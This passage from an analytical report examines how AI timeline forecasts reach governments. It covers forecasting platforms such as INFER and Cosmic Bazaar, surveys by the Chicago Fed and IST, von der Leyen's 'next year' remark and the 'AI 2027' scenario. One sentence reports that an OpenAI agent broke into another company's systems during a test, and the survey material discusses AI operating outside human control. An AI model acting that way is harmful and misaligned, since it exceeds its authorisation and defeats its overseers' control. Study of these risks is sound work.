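However, the government wasn't paying for INFER. Open Philanthropy recommended a two-year grant of $7,993,780 to the Maryland laboratory for the work. It also funded the white paper by Ciocca and colleagues, which urged the government to adopt such platforms. An agency that gets forecasts free can ask for them out of mild curiosity and ignore the answers. One of Samotin's interviewees had advised finding a senior supporter inside government, preferably somebody who controlled a budget, but the grant allowed INFER to start without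 one.

INFER moved to RAND in February 2024 and became the RAND Forecasting Initiative that September. At the time of the move, RAND (2024) described expansion to classified government sites as a goal, so the internal platforms expected in 2022 had apparently either not opened by then or not lasted.

RAND (2024) published an overview of the initiative's impact that December. Forecasters had answered 124 questions during the year, some for RAND's own researchers. One group of researchers was studying whether China could make advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on computer chips, and how US export controls affected China's plans. It was comparing the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND analysts. A researcher said the results would help inform proposals for American leadership in AI.

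The initiative also collected forecasts for an unnamed "U.S. government stakeholder" on several security risks, including China's AI technology. This is the clearest sign that an official body asked for and received forecasts about AI. RAND says the forecasts were meant to make decision makers more aware of unlikely but serious events, which would be conceptual use at most. The overview doesn't name any decision that a forecast changed.

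INFER was supposed to take policymakers' questions and return the answers to them, but the lithography project had a less direct route to officials. Its forecasts went to RAND researchers, who would use them in advice that an official might not read.

### How the programme ended

In May 2025, RAND still wanted the initiative to become the world's leading crowd forecasting organisation on policy questions (RAND, 2025), but it has since closed. RAND's notice on the archived site gives no date or reason for the closure. The site lists final totals of 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 questions.

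The archive contains the forecasters' accuracy rankings and 298 scored questions, with their outcomes and a history of the crowd's forecasts, so anyone can check how accurate the crowd was. It has no comparable record of who in government received a forecast or what they did with it, though the programme had set out to improve both.

Over seven forecasting seasons and three host institutions, agencies had plenty of time to decide that they needed the forecasts, but apparently none paid to keep the platform open. This doesn't prove that officials found the forecasts useless. Some may have used them in classified work, and good programmes lose their funding too.

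The same small group of supporters may have found all three hosts for the idea, so the number of hosts doesn't necessarily reflect growing demand from government either. Jason Matheny, the founder of CSET and head of RAND, presented IARPA's forecasting contest to potential research teams in 2010.

RAND's researchers continue to promote the method. Christopher Dictus of the forecasting initiative taught a class for officials interested in foresight, which the OECD published as *Crowdsourced forecasting in support of government foresight* (2025). *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents forecasting as an addition to intelligence analysts' existing methods. Analysts may find this more modest proposal easier to accept than a separate platform.

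The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo to an incoming administration, urged the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to "resume" its work on crowd forecasting. It suggested two organisations that could build a pilot programme, including the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which no longer exists.

### Cosmic Bazaar

The British government opened its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies forecasting whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date or how far Covid rates would fall. They enter probabilities directly instead of trading shares. The site ranks them by accuracy but offers no other reward.

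Ciocca and colleagues presented Cosmic Bazaar, the UK government's forecasting platform, as a possible model for the United States, mainly because so many people had joined. In its first year, about 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts. By November 2021 the number of forecasts had reached 19,000.

However, high participation is poor evidence of influence. Cosmic Bazaar collected about eight forecasts per person in its first year. The American classified market collected about 44 per person over its lifetime but was cited only a handful of times. Measuring Cosmic Bazaar's influence would require counting how often its forecasts appear in British intelligence assessments and asking ministers whether they noticed them.

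The UK platform has one clear advantage over the American market: its owner can put forecasts in front of analysts as part of their normal work, even if it can't make ministers read them. According to RAND's *RFI Blog*, the UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment runs the platform, so it belongs to an office concerned with how the government assesses intelligence. The American market belonged to a research funder that didn't want to operate it.

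In February 2023, Cosmic Bazaar and INFER agreed to ask their forecasters some of the same questions. INFER planned to look for early warnings and for places where the two groups disagreed. A disagreement between British officials and a mostly American public crowd could show an analyst where to look for information that only one side had.

### Japan's Delphi surveys

Japan has tied forecasting to government planning for much longer. Since 1971, its government has used the Delphi method to survey experts on future technology about every five years. The experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again, which lets them change their minds without arguing with a senior colleague in public.

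The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, a government research institute, now runs the surveys. The 2019 survey covered about 700 possible developments, including some in AI. For each one, experts estimated both when it would be technically possible and when it would be in use in society. Having both dates makes it harder to confuse them, a mistake RAND's review made with ESPAI's date for full automation.

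The institute timed the 2019 survey to inform the five-year science and technology plan that began in 2021. This gave the people drafting the plan a reason to look at the forecasts and a deadline for using them. The American platforms seldom provided either. It is still hard to show that the forecasts changed the plan, because a national plan sets broad priorities and draws on many other sources, and officials could easily have chosen to support AI research without any survey.

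### A survey in a central bank's series

In March 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, a regional bank in the US central banking system, published the survey by Karger and colleagues as a working paper on AI and the economy. The United Nations panel quoted the survey's productivity figures. Karger works at the bank.

The team contacted 4,866 experts between October 2025 and February 2026, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. After checking that respondents belonged to the intended groups, the team kept 69 economists and 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organisations. It also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, compared with about 16 minutes for ESPAI, and experts earned $100 an hour.

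The economists who took part were younger, less often cited and more often European than those invited. Only two came from the team's list of especially well-known economists. The team gave some answers extra weight to correct for experience and location, which barely changed the results. This weighting can't correct for differences in opinion unrelated to either factor.

Respondents considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, which closely resembles LEAP's, it surpasses every freelance software engineer and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. Economists on average gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. The team asked for probabilities, so the 14% doesn't share the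 flaw in LEAP's 23%.

The respondents then forecast the US economy, both overall and on the assumption that each scenario came true. This table gives the median forecasts of yearly growth in economic output:

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
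| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The overall forecast of 2.5% annual growth is half a percentage point above the typical medium-term forecast from governments and private forecasters. Over five years, that difference would make the economy about 2.5% larger than they expect. This would matter far more to a treasury estimating tax revenue than the year when machines might outperform people at every task.

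The job forecasts are easier to misquote. Economists expect the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. They attribute about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. Much of the rest would happen anyway as the population ages, so attributing the whole fall to AI would overstate its effect roughly twofold.

Karger's team also asked which policies people supported. Among the economists, 72% favoured retraining workers for an economy with AI, 37% a universal basic income, and 14% a government job guarantee. These are opinions about measures that a legislature could vote on. The team also asked respondents to forecast how six policies would affect growth and employment. Those forecasts are more directly relevant to an official choosing between policies than a predicted date for AGI.

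The central bank's name should help the survey reach government economists, who are more likely to follow a Federal Reserve series than an AI forecasting website. The survey also covers quantities these economists already forecast. Karger and colleagues compare their growth figures with those of the Federal Reserve, the White House budget office and the Congressional Budget Office, so officials can see where the figures differ.

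But the bank's name could also give the forecasts more authority than they have, if readers mistake the 2.5% figure for the Fed's own forecast. The bank doesn't edit its working papers, the paper carries a notice that the views aren't necessarily those of the bank or the Federal Reserve System, and Open Philanthropy paid for the research.

The team thanks people at a Congressional Budget Office seminar for their comments, which supports the Forecasting Research Institute's statement that it has presented work there. It also means that people at the office discussed the project before the paper came out. There is no public sign so far that the office changed a projection because of this work. Such a change would be easier to trace than most, because the office publishes its growth forecasts and explains the assumptions behind them.

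## Company statements, scenarios and news coverage as competing sources

Officials can find predicted dates for advanced AI without consulting a survey or a forecasting platform. Company chiefs offer dates in interviews and blog posts, other writers build scenarios around similar dates, and journalists report both. Nobody seems to have counted how often political leaders cite surveys on AI timelines. But in the few prominent cases where outsiders can see the sources, company chiefs appear repeatedly and timeline surveys hardly at all.

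### Von der Leyen and "next year"

On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued for a more flexible EU budget. The EU had allocated 90% of its current budget in advance, and she thought this left too little room for surprises. She gave AI as one example (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025). When the EU negotiated that budget, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but the Commission now expected this "already next year".

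Von der Leyen had been more cautious three months earlier in Paris, where she said that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, 2025). In May she said "we" instead of "some", which made an outside opinion sound like the Commission's own forecast.

She didn't explain in either passage what it would mean to "approach human reasoning", which matters because AI's abilities in 2025 were very uneven. As Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, AI models could reach gold-medal standard in a mathematics olympiad, but Anthropic's Claude couldn't reliably run a small vending machine business. The forecast had nearly come true already or was very bold, depending on which of these tasks counts as human reasoning.

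The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, made a freedom of information request to find out where the forecast had come from. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports that the Commission eventually supplied the sources and quotations behind the sentence. According to ICCL, they were statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. All three run companies that profit when governments and investors expect rapid progress in AI.

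This account of the disclosure comes from the group that requested it and was dissatisfied with the answer. However, the Commission didn't dispute the list in its reply to the press, as RTÉ reported it in *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*.

The names are a plausible source for "next year" in von der Leyen's sentence, but she named no source for "around 2050". That date falls between Müller and Bostrom's 2040 and the date of about 2060 from ESPAI's early rounds, so it could have come indirectly from a survey. A speechwriter could equally have chosen it as a round number.

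### The scientists' objection

ICCL published an open letter to von der Leyen on 10 November 2025. It had 73 signatories from Europe, the UK and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). Within a week, more than 200 people had signed.

A Czech blog post, *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), reproduces the opening of the letter. The signatories said the three chiefs' claims were marketing statements driven by "profit-motive and ideology", and argued that repeating them damaged Europe's reputation as a source of scientific knowledge. They asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement and check such claims more carefully in future. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, they also wanted the Commission to have independent scientific advice.

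A Commission spokesperson told reporters that the Commission wasn't predicting human-level AI for the following year, only saying that progress had been faster than older forecasts suggested and that plans should allow for different scenarios. That position is sensible but hard to reconcile with "now we expect this to happen already next year".

The signatories had good reason to object to the Commission's sources. Its president could have asked for a review of the evidence, for which three company chiefs are a poor substitute. The signatories had a weaker case for treating the forecast as baseless, because a commercial motive is a reason to check a claim but doesn't make it false. The AI researchers who answered ESPAI in 2023 gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, and HLMI is a much harder standard than "approaching" human reasoning.

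A survey would also have supported von der Leyen's argument. ESPAI's date for HLMI came 13 years closer, which was a good reason not to fix spending seven years in advance, and she could have cited it without making any claim about 2026. But a 13-year shift is less striking than a jump from 2050 to next year, and someone would have had to explain HLMI.

The forecast probably had little effect on the budget proposal. Von der Leyen also cited floods, the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the energy crisis to justify flexibility, and she could have made the same case without the two sentences on AI. This looks like the symbolic use of forecasts described earlier, except that the forecast came from companies instead of researchers.

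*AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) argues that the damage goes further. Shrishak works with ICCL and signed the letter. The paper cites the Commission's AI Continent plan, which expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". It also quotes Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, who said that machines now surpassed human intelligence and endorsed Huang in the same speech.

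These examples show that the language of company chiefs has spread among European politicians. Shrishak and Birhane then list public spending on AI, such as about €7 million over three years for the Commission's own chatbot project, along with the EU's aim of tripling its data centre capacity. They don't show that any of this spending depended on a predicted date for human-level AI, and a government can want a chatbot or a data centre because of what AI already does.

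### The quotation returns to Brussels

When a president repeats a forecast, others can cite the president for it. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that advises on European policy, quoted von der Leyen's sentence in its work on AI and jobs. It interpreted the quote as an admission that the speed of AI progress had surprised senior policymakers.

The same think tank then published the report by Negele and colleagues jointly with RAND Europe in December 2025. Its first paragraph quotes von der Leyen to show that senior politicians now talk openly about AI approaching human ability. The introduction doesn't mention Amodei, Altman or Huang. (The researchers finished their literature review in November, the month when ICCL published the letter.)

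Negele and colleagues based their own forecast on expert surveys, forecasting platforms and trend models, and checked whether a lack of computing power, data or better algorithms would block progress. They concluded that AGI, which they define as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. Their forecast has a much more careful basis than three company chiefs' statements, and their conclusions don't depend on von der Leyen being right.

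Their main recommendation is for Commission President von der Leyen to order a report on preparing for AGI, and they cite her own statement as evidence that the subject has become urgent. An adviser who took her statement and the companies' claims as separate signs that AGI is close would be counting the same claims twice.

Newspapers also changed the statement. The headline on Combs's article describes von der Leyen's comments as being about "superintelligence", which the article defines as AI that would surpass human reasoning, but she had talked about AI that would *approach* it. Her critics also used the word because they were attacking the company chiefs' wider claims, which may explain the mistake. A reader of the headline would think she had predicted something far more extreme.

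### A memo to the president

The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, wrote a six-page memo for the incoming US president in January 2025. The memo, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, is about winning a competition with China. In the background section, the think tank writes that "the next level of AGI" is "expected to be here this year".

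The footnote to that sentence cites two sources for the expectation of AGI that year. One is a blog post, "Reflections", by Altman, who heads a company building AGI, and the other is a magazine article by Ylli Bajraktari, president of the think tank that wrote the memo. None of the memo's 26 footnotes cites a timeline survey.

The wording is also easy to misread. The think tank uses a framework that divides AGI into levels, and it says later that the "virtuoso" levels haven't arrived. So "the next level of AGI" could mean much less than machines that match people at most work. A reader who skipped the footnote on levels would probably take the sentence to mean that AGI itself was due within twelve months.

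The memo's recommendations include several national programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project, a steering committee that would report to the president for six months, and options for attacking other countries' AGI systems. Most of the argument for them relies on comparisons with China in investment, electricity and chips, so it would still apply if the date were later, though the case for doing everything at once would be weaker. A president can't judge this from the memo, because it gives no probability for "this year" and no alternative date.

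Altman's views also appear in other places officials might look. He was one of the Commission's three named sources. The Federation of American Scientists took one of its dates from him when it summarised the AGI forum in the US Capitol. The same "Reflections" post appears near the start of "AI 2027", the best-known AI scenario.

### "AI 2027" and its readers

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 onwards, with estimates of how much computing power it uses and what its AI models can do. It then splits into two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the team's text to make it more engaging.

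The scenario "AI 2027" was written one period at a time, then scrapped and rewritten from the start. About 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and comments from more than 100 readers helped to shape it. "AI 2027" says it aims for accuracy and doesn't recommend any of the events it describes. It opens with predictions by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that AGI would arrive within five years, to explain why the subject deserves attention.

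In May 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the AI 2027 scenario. Few survey teams can name a reader of that rank. Vance's remark is good evidence that he saw the scenario, but it doesn't show that he believed its dates or changed a decision because of them.

Eli Lifland, who helped write the scenario, has the highest all-time score on the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The initiative's forecasts had little visible effect on officials, but the scenario reached the vice president within weeks.

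The year in the title has caused confusion, because someone who read only the title would naturally take 2027 as the date by which the writers thought AGI would probably exist. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%.

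### Revised dates

The team has revised its forecasts several times and has also changed which event it forecasts. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a later stage, at which a company would prefer its automated researchers to the world's best human research team working without AI.

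*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this figure to about 75% in July. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecast dates earlier, partly because new models were completing longer software tasks than expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made a further small change in August, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made the largest change on 10 November.

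| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 |
| February 2026 | At 65% of the scenario's pace, the story's 2027 events would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is mid-2028 |
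| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All six writers think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown |

In November they also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the original story's schedule.

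Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's estimate is evidence only about AI's contribution to AI research. The estimate can't show how quickly an excellent AI researcher would lead to AI that beats experts in other fields, where useful data may be slow to collect. People who expect superintelligence much later often disagree about that step, so the estimate gives them no particular reason to change their minds about it. They would have more reason to accept the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher.

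Nine days after the revision, Croxton (2026) covered the new forecasts for Defense One's military readership in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, under a headline that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The headline is accurate, but "may" would be equally accurate for a 5% or a 50% chance. It also omits the condition about a deliberate slowdown, which few people other than officials could bring about.

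Von der Leyen had also said "next year" eighteen months earlier, but she was talking about AI that approaches human reasoning. The November forecast was for AI at least as good as the best experts at nearly everything. Short news reports tend to leave out these definitions, so a defence official who remembered both statements might conclude that AI is always said to be a year away.

The revisions also make a story harder to use than a survey in one respect. Someone who read "AI 2027" in May 2025 and never returned to it would have missed the move to 2029 and back. The team publishes each change, which is much better than most company chiefs do, but the updates are technical blog posts rather than stories, so they are unlikely to reach everyone who enjoyed the original.

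### Testing a story against expert information

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment that tested an idea close to the common assumption that politicians prefer stories to statistics. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislators' offices about AI policy.

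Each office received an email with a story about AI, expert information about AI, or background on the think tank, which served as the comparison. The emails also emphasised either international competition or ethics. That makes six versions, each sent to roughly 1,200 offices if the groups were equal. The researchers counted who clicked on links to further material, and who registered for and attended an online seminar.

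In a randomized experiment, stories engaged legislators as well as expert information did, even though AI policy is a technical subject on which legislators might be expected to want facts from specialists. Because the legislators were assigned at random, prior interest in AI can't explain the result. This makes the experiment much stronger evidence than an anecdote about what one politician has read.

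But stories and evidence did equally well, which doesn't support the stronger claim that stories beat evidence. Clicking on a link also takes only a moment, and the person clicking may have been an assistant. Schiff and Schiff call stories "just as persuasive", but clicks and attendance don't show whether anyone believed the email, remembered it or voted differently.

The experiment also bears only indirectly on timelines. The researchers ran it about a year before ChatGPT came out, when state legislators were much less familiar with AI. They compared kinds of messages about AI policy rather than a scenario with a survey median. A more relevant test would send some offices the opening of "AI 2027" and others a page of ESPAI results, then ask all of them months later when they expected AGI.

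### Why a company chief's date travels further

If stories don't have a large built-in advantage over expert information, something else must explain the success of "AI 2027" and of the companies' dates. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, which reports a trial with state legislators, Scott, Collier and colleagues summarise earlier findings that policymakers are most likely to use research when it is timely, relevant and brief, and when they can interact with the people who produced it.

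Company chiefs' forecasts are recent, easy to find and easy to quote. In May 2025, a speechwriter for von der Leyen could have found a fresh quotation from Altman in minutes, while the newest ESPAI answers were 19 months old and LEAP hadn't started collecting any. A chief's date also fits into half a sentence, whereas ESPAI's results need two dates and two definitions to avoid misleading people.

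The heads of AI companies also meet political leaders in person. In June 2026 von der Leyen addressed a meeting of G7 and technology leaders in Evian, France, that included Amodei, according to The Sun Daily's *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'* (2026). The US authorities had just forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models, so she had urgent reasons to talk to him that were unrelated to AI timelines. Officials who deal with AI companies over security or investment will also hear what the companies expect, but they have no similar need to meet the people who run surveys.

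Leaders who want to show that the world is changing quickly also look for the most dramatic respectable claim. Survey researchers rarely supply one, but when they do, as with the 10% chance of extinction, journalists and politicians repeat it widely. How much attention a forecast gets may therefore depend more on how striking it is than on whether it comes from a company or an academic.

### What insiders may know

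The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen treated the chief executives' jobs as a reason to distrust them, but those jobs also give the executives information that outsiders lack. They see models months before the public does, and they know how much computing power their companies have ordered for the next ones. When Amodei predicts what AI will do next year, he is partly describing his own company's plans.

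The people who answer surveys often lack this information, and industry researchers were less likely than others to answer ESPAI in 2023. Todd (2026) finds in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that company leaders were slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, while AI experts and superforecasters were too cautious. If that holds up, an official who listened to company leaders but assumed somewhat later dates would have been better informed than one who ignored them.

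However, inside knowledge is most useful for short-term forecasts. A company's plans are a good guide to its next model, but offer very little information about 2034, when the science ministry's ten-year review would take place. The outcome by then will depend on research that nobody has done yet and on how other industries and governments respond. A company chief has no obvious advantage over an outside specialist in predicting these developments, but still has a financial interest in what is predicted.

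Officials also can't check a chief executive's private evidence, and they usually get a date without a probability. A minister could ask a company that expects human-level AI next year to define the term, give a probability, and let someone score the forecast afterwards. LEAP already puts such questions to AI company staff, although these staff may not know what their chief executive knows.

METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic is a useful middle ground because METR, an outside evaluator that doesn't sell AI models, examined what was happening inside the company. It published a range wide enough to show its uncertainty. The AI Futures Project still had to turn that range into a date, and Tadepalli still disputes the result, but they can at least argue about evidence that an outsider has examined.

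## What officials themselves expect from AI

If forecasts reach officials, officials' beliefs may reflect them. Of two American surveys of those beliefs, one covers when national security specialists expect AGI, and the other covers what local politicians expect AI to do to their communities and their country.

### Who answered the national security survey

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, launched its survey project in October 2025. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the advocacy group that also helped fund the AGI forum in the Capitol, funded the project and was IST's partner on it. The project's web page, *AI Risk Barometer*, says that national security leaders and AI researchers "aren't speaking the same language" about AI's risks.

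*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, September 2026) reports that IST sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed questionnaires between 30 April and 15 July. Two of the paper's four authors work for the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP and advised IST on the questions.

Most respondents (87%) work or have worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. Almost half of those with government experience have served in the Defense Department, and about a third in the State Department or the Executive Office of the President. The respondents include retired generals and former under secretaries. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute said at the launch that her institute had previously found this group very difficult to reach (Mauro 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually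 Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

IST counts current and former officials together, so it is unclear how many of the 111 could act on their beliefs today.

IST recruited respondents through its professional networks, asked them to suggest others, and offered $150 for a questionnaire that took 30 to 50 minutes. More than 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Officials working on unrelated matters, such as fishing rights or military fuel supplies, were unlikely to be invited. IST acknowledges that its sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important issue. Sarma and colleagues raise a similar concern about surveys of AI researchers, who may be unusually optimistic about their own field. The IST results are therefore best read as the views of Washington's AI specialists rather than of its officials in general.

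### AGI in 2032, superintelligence in 2038

IST defined an "AGI-like" system as one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Respondents gave their best guess for the year such a system would emerge, and the years by which they saw a 10% and a 90% chance of it emerging. The median best guess was 2032, two years before the science ministry's ten-year review would take place.

In IST's summary, 63% of respondents expect AGI by 2032 and 80% expect it by 2035. These are shares of people, not probabilities, so a respondent whose best guess is 2035 thinks the chance of AGI by then is only about even. A hurried reader could easily make the same mistake that the Forecasting Research Institute made with LEAP's 23%.

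The median year given for the move from AGI to superintelligence was 2038. IST defined superintelligence as significantly surpassing people in all domains. Twenty respondents, 18% of the sample, said the move would never happen. IST also reports that 81% expect it within ten years of AGI, but this figure probably excludes those twenty. If it included them, practically everyone else would have to expect superintelligence within ten years of AGI.

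Seventeen people gave their three years in an impossible order, such as a late year before the best guess. IST discarded their early and late years but kept their best guesses, whereas the ESPAI team removed such answers. People who misread the question may not have given very meaningful best guesses either, but seventeen answers probably didn't move the median far.

Among respondents, 39% were confident that reliable warning signs would come before AGI, and 39% were sceptical. A government that plans to wait for clear evidence before acting is relying on such signs.

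IST's respondents expected AGI in six years but disagreed on how to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, with 38% choosing a balance, 32% leaning towards safety and 29% towards speed.

### How much danger they see

The median respondent to the survey gave a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, and 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. But the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with clusters towards both ends, so relatively few respondents held a view close to the median.

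It is also unclear what respondents thought "outside human control" meant. In another question, 39% ranked people gradually ceding decisions to AI among their top three threats. A respondent thinking of this could give a high probability without imagining an AI that resists its operators. On 21 July, six days after the survey closed, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. On a loose reading of the phrase, that incident already counts as AI operating outside human control.

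The answers about catastrophe suggest that many respondents had something fairly mild in mind. Only 26% gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, even though this question covered a longer period and any way AI might cause the catastrophe. Most put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%.

These figures are hard to compare with forecasters' because the surveys asked about very different levels of harm. In LEAP's ninth wave, which ran during IST's survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. IST's catastrophe has to kill 200,000 times as many people, so the higher percentages don't show that forecasters are far more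 worried than security specialists, though an official who saw both surveys might think so.

Speakers at the launch described some of the results differently from the survey. According to Mauro, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who helped write the report, said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, so the typical respondent thought it probably wouldn't. Another speaker said 70% believed AI already raised the risk of biological weapons and 33% thought it would within two to three years. In the survey, 33% of those who answered this optional section said it already did and 37% said it would within two to three years, which together make 70%.

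IST also states in its foreword that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, or about 34 people, which is under a third of the whole sample. Only slightly more of the 56 put the risk above their own limit (45%) than below it (39%), and the other 16% put it in the same range.

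### Whether their dates match the forecasters'

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that respondents' timelines "sit close to the professional forecasting community's predictions". They don't give the forecasters' dates in that sentence, so the claim needs checking against the main surveys and Metaculus.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that Metaculus forecasters gave even odds of AGI by 2033, on a question that sets four conditions for it. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), a self-published review, reports a date of February 2028 for an easier Metaculus question about "weakly general AI". The table uses AI Impacts' own definitions for ESPAI and the Forecasting Research Institute's for LEAP.

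| Group | When they answered | What they were dating | Middle forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| IST respondents | 30 April–15 July 2026 | AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | As of February 2026 | A system that meets an easier set of tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus, AGI | As of February 2026 | A system that meets four set conditions | 2033 |
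| LEAP superforecasters | 20 April–11 May 2026 | AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of non-physical tasks, at up to five times the human cost, assuming most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists | 2047 |
| LEAP experts | 20 April–11 May 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| ESPAI researchers, HLMI | October 2023 | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
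| ESPAI researchers, full automation of labour | October 2023 | Machines that could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |

IST's footnotes to the claim cite two sources. One is the Metaculus question on weakly general AI. Its forecast date is about four years earlier than the officials', and its standard is much lower. The other is a model by the AI Futures Project, whose lead forecaster gave even odds in August that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. Both sources give earlier dates than the officials did, for different kinds of AI.

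The Metaculus question on AGI best supports IST's claim, since its date is only a year later than the officials'. Even this match is uncertain, because the Metaculus figure is from February and IST opened its survey just after Anthropic announced Mythos, which may well have changed forecasts.

LEAP's results are strong evidence against the claim. LEAP's eighth wave overlapped with IST's survey by almost two weeks, so both groups had seen much of the same news. LEAP's superforecasters gave a date 15 years later than the officials did, and its experts gave one 18 years later, even though LEAP's definition leaves out physical work. Dropping LEAP's assumption that the panel will eventually agree would make its dates even later.

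Part of the gap could come from LEAP's stricter wording about cost and quality, or from the time a panel would need to reach agreement. But superforecasters, whom most readers would think of as professional forecasters, give different dates from the officials. Two staff members of the Forecasting Research Institute helped write the IST report, which came out three months after the institute published LEAP's figures in June.

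The officials' dates are close to those on one public platform but far from those of the main expert panel. An official who hears that forecasters agree with 2032 has little reason to look for other forecasts.

Working in policy doesn't seem to explain the early dates. *Introducing LEAP* reports no systematic difference between the beliefs of policy professionals and those of computer scientists, economists and industry staff. This suggests that wording and recruitment matter more than respondents' jobs, although the result comes from LEAP's first three waves, before the survey included a question about the date of AGI.

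### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) used a much better sample in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, though they didn't ask for a date. They surveyed 524 elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. The polling organisation CivicPulse drew random samples from counties, towns and townships with more than 1,000 residents. Two members of the team had also worked on the 2019 timeline survey of AI researchers.

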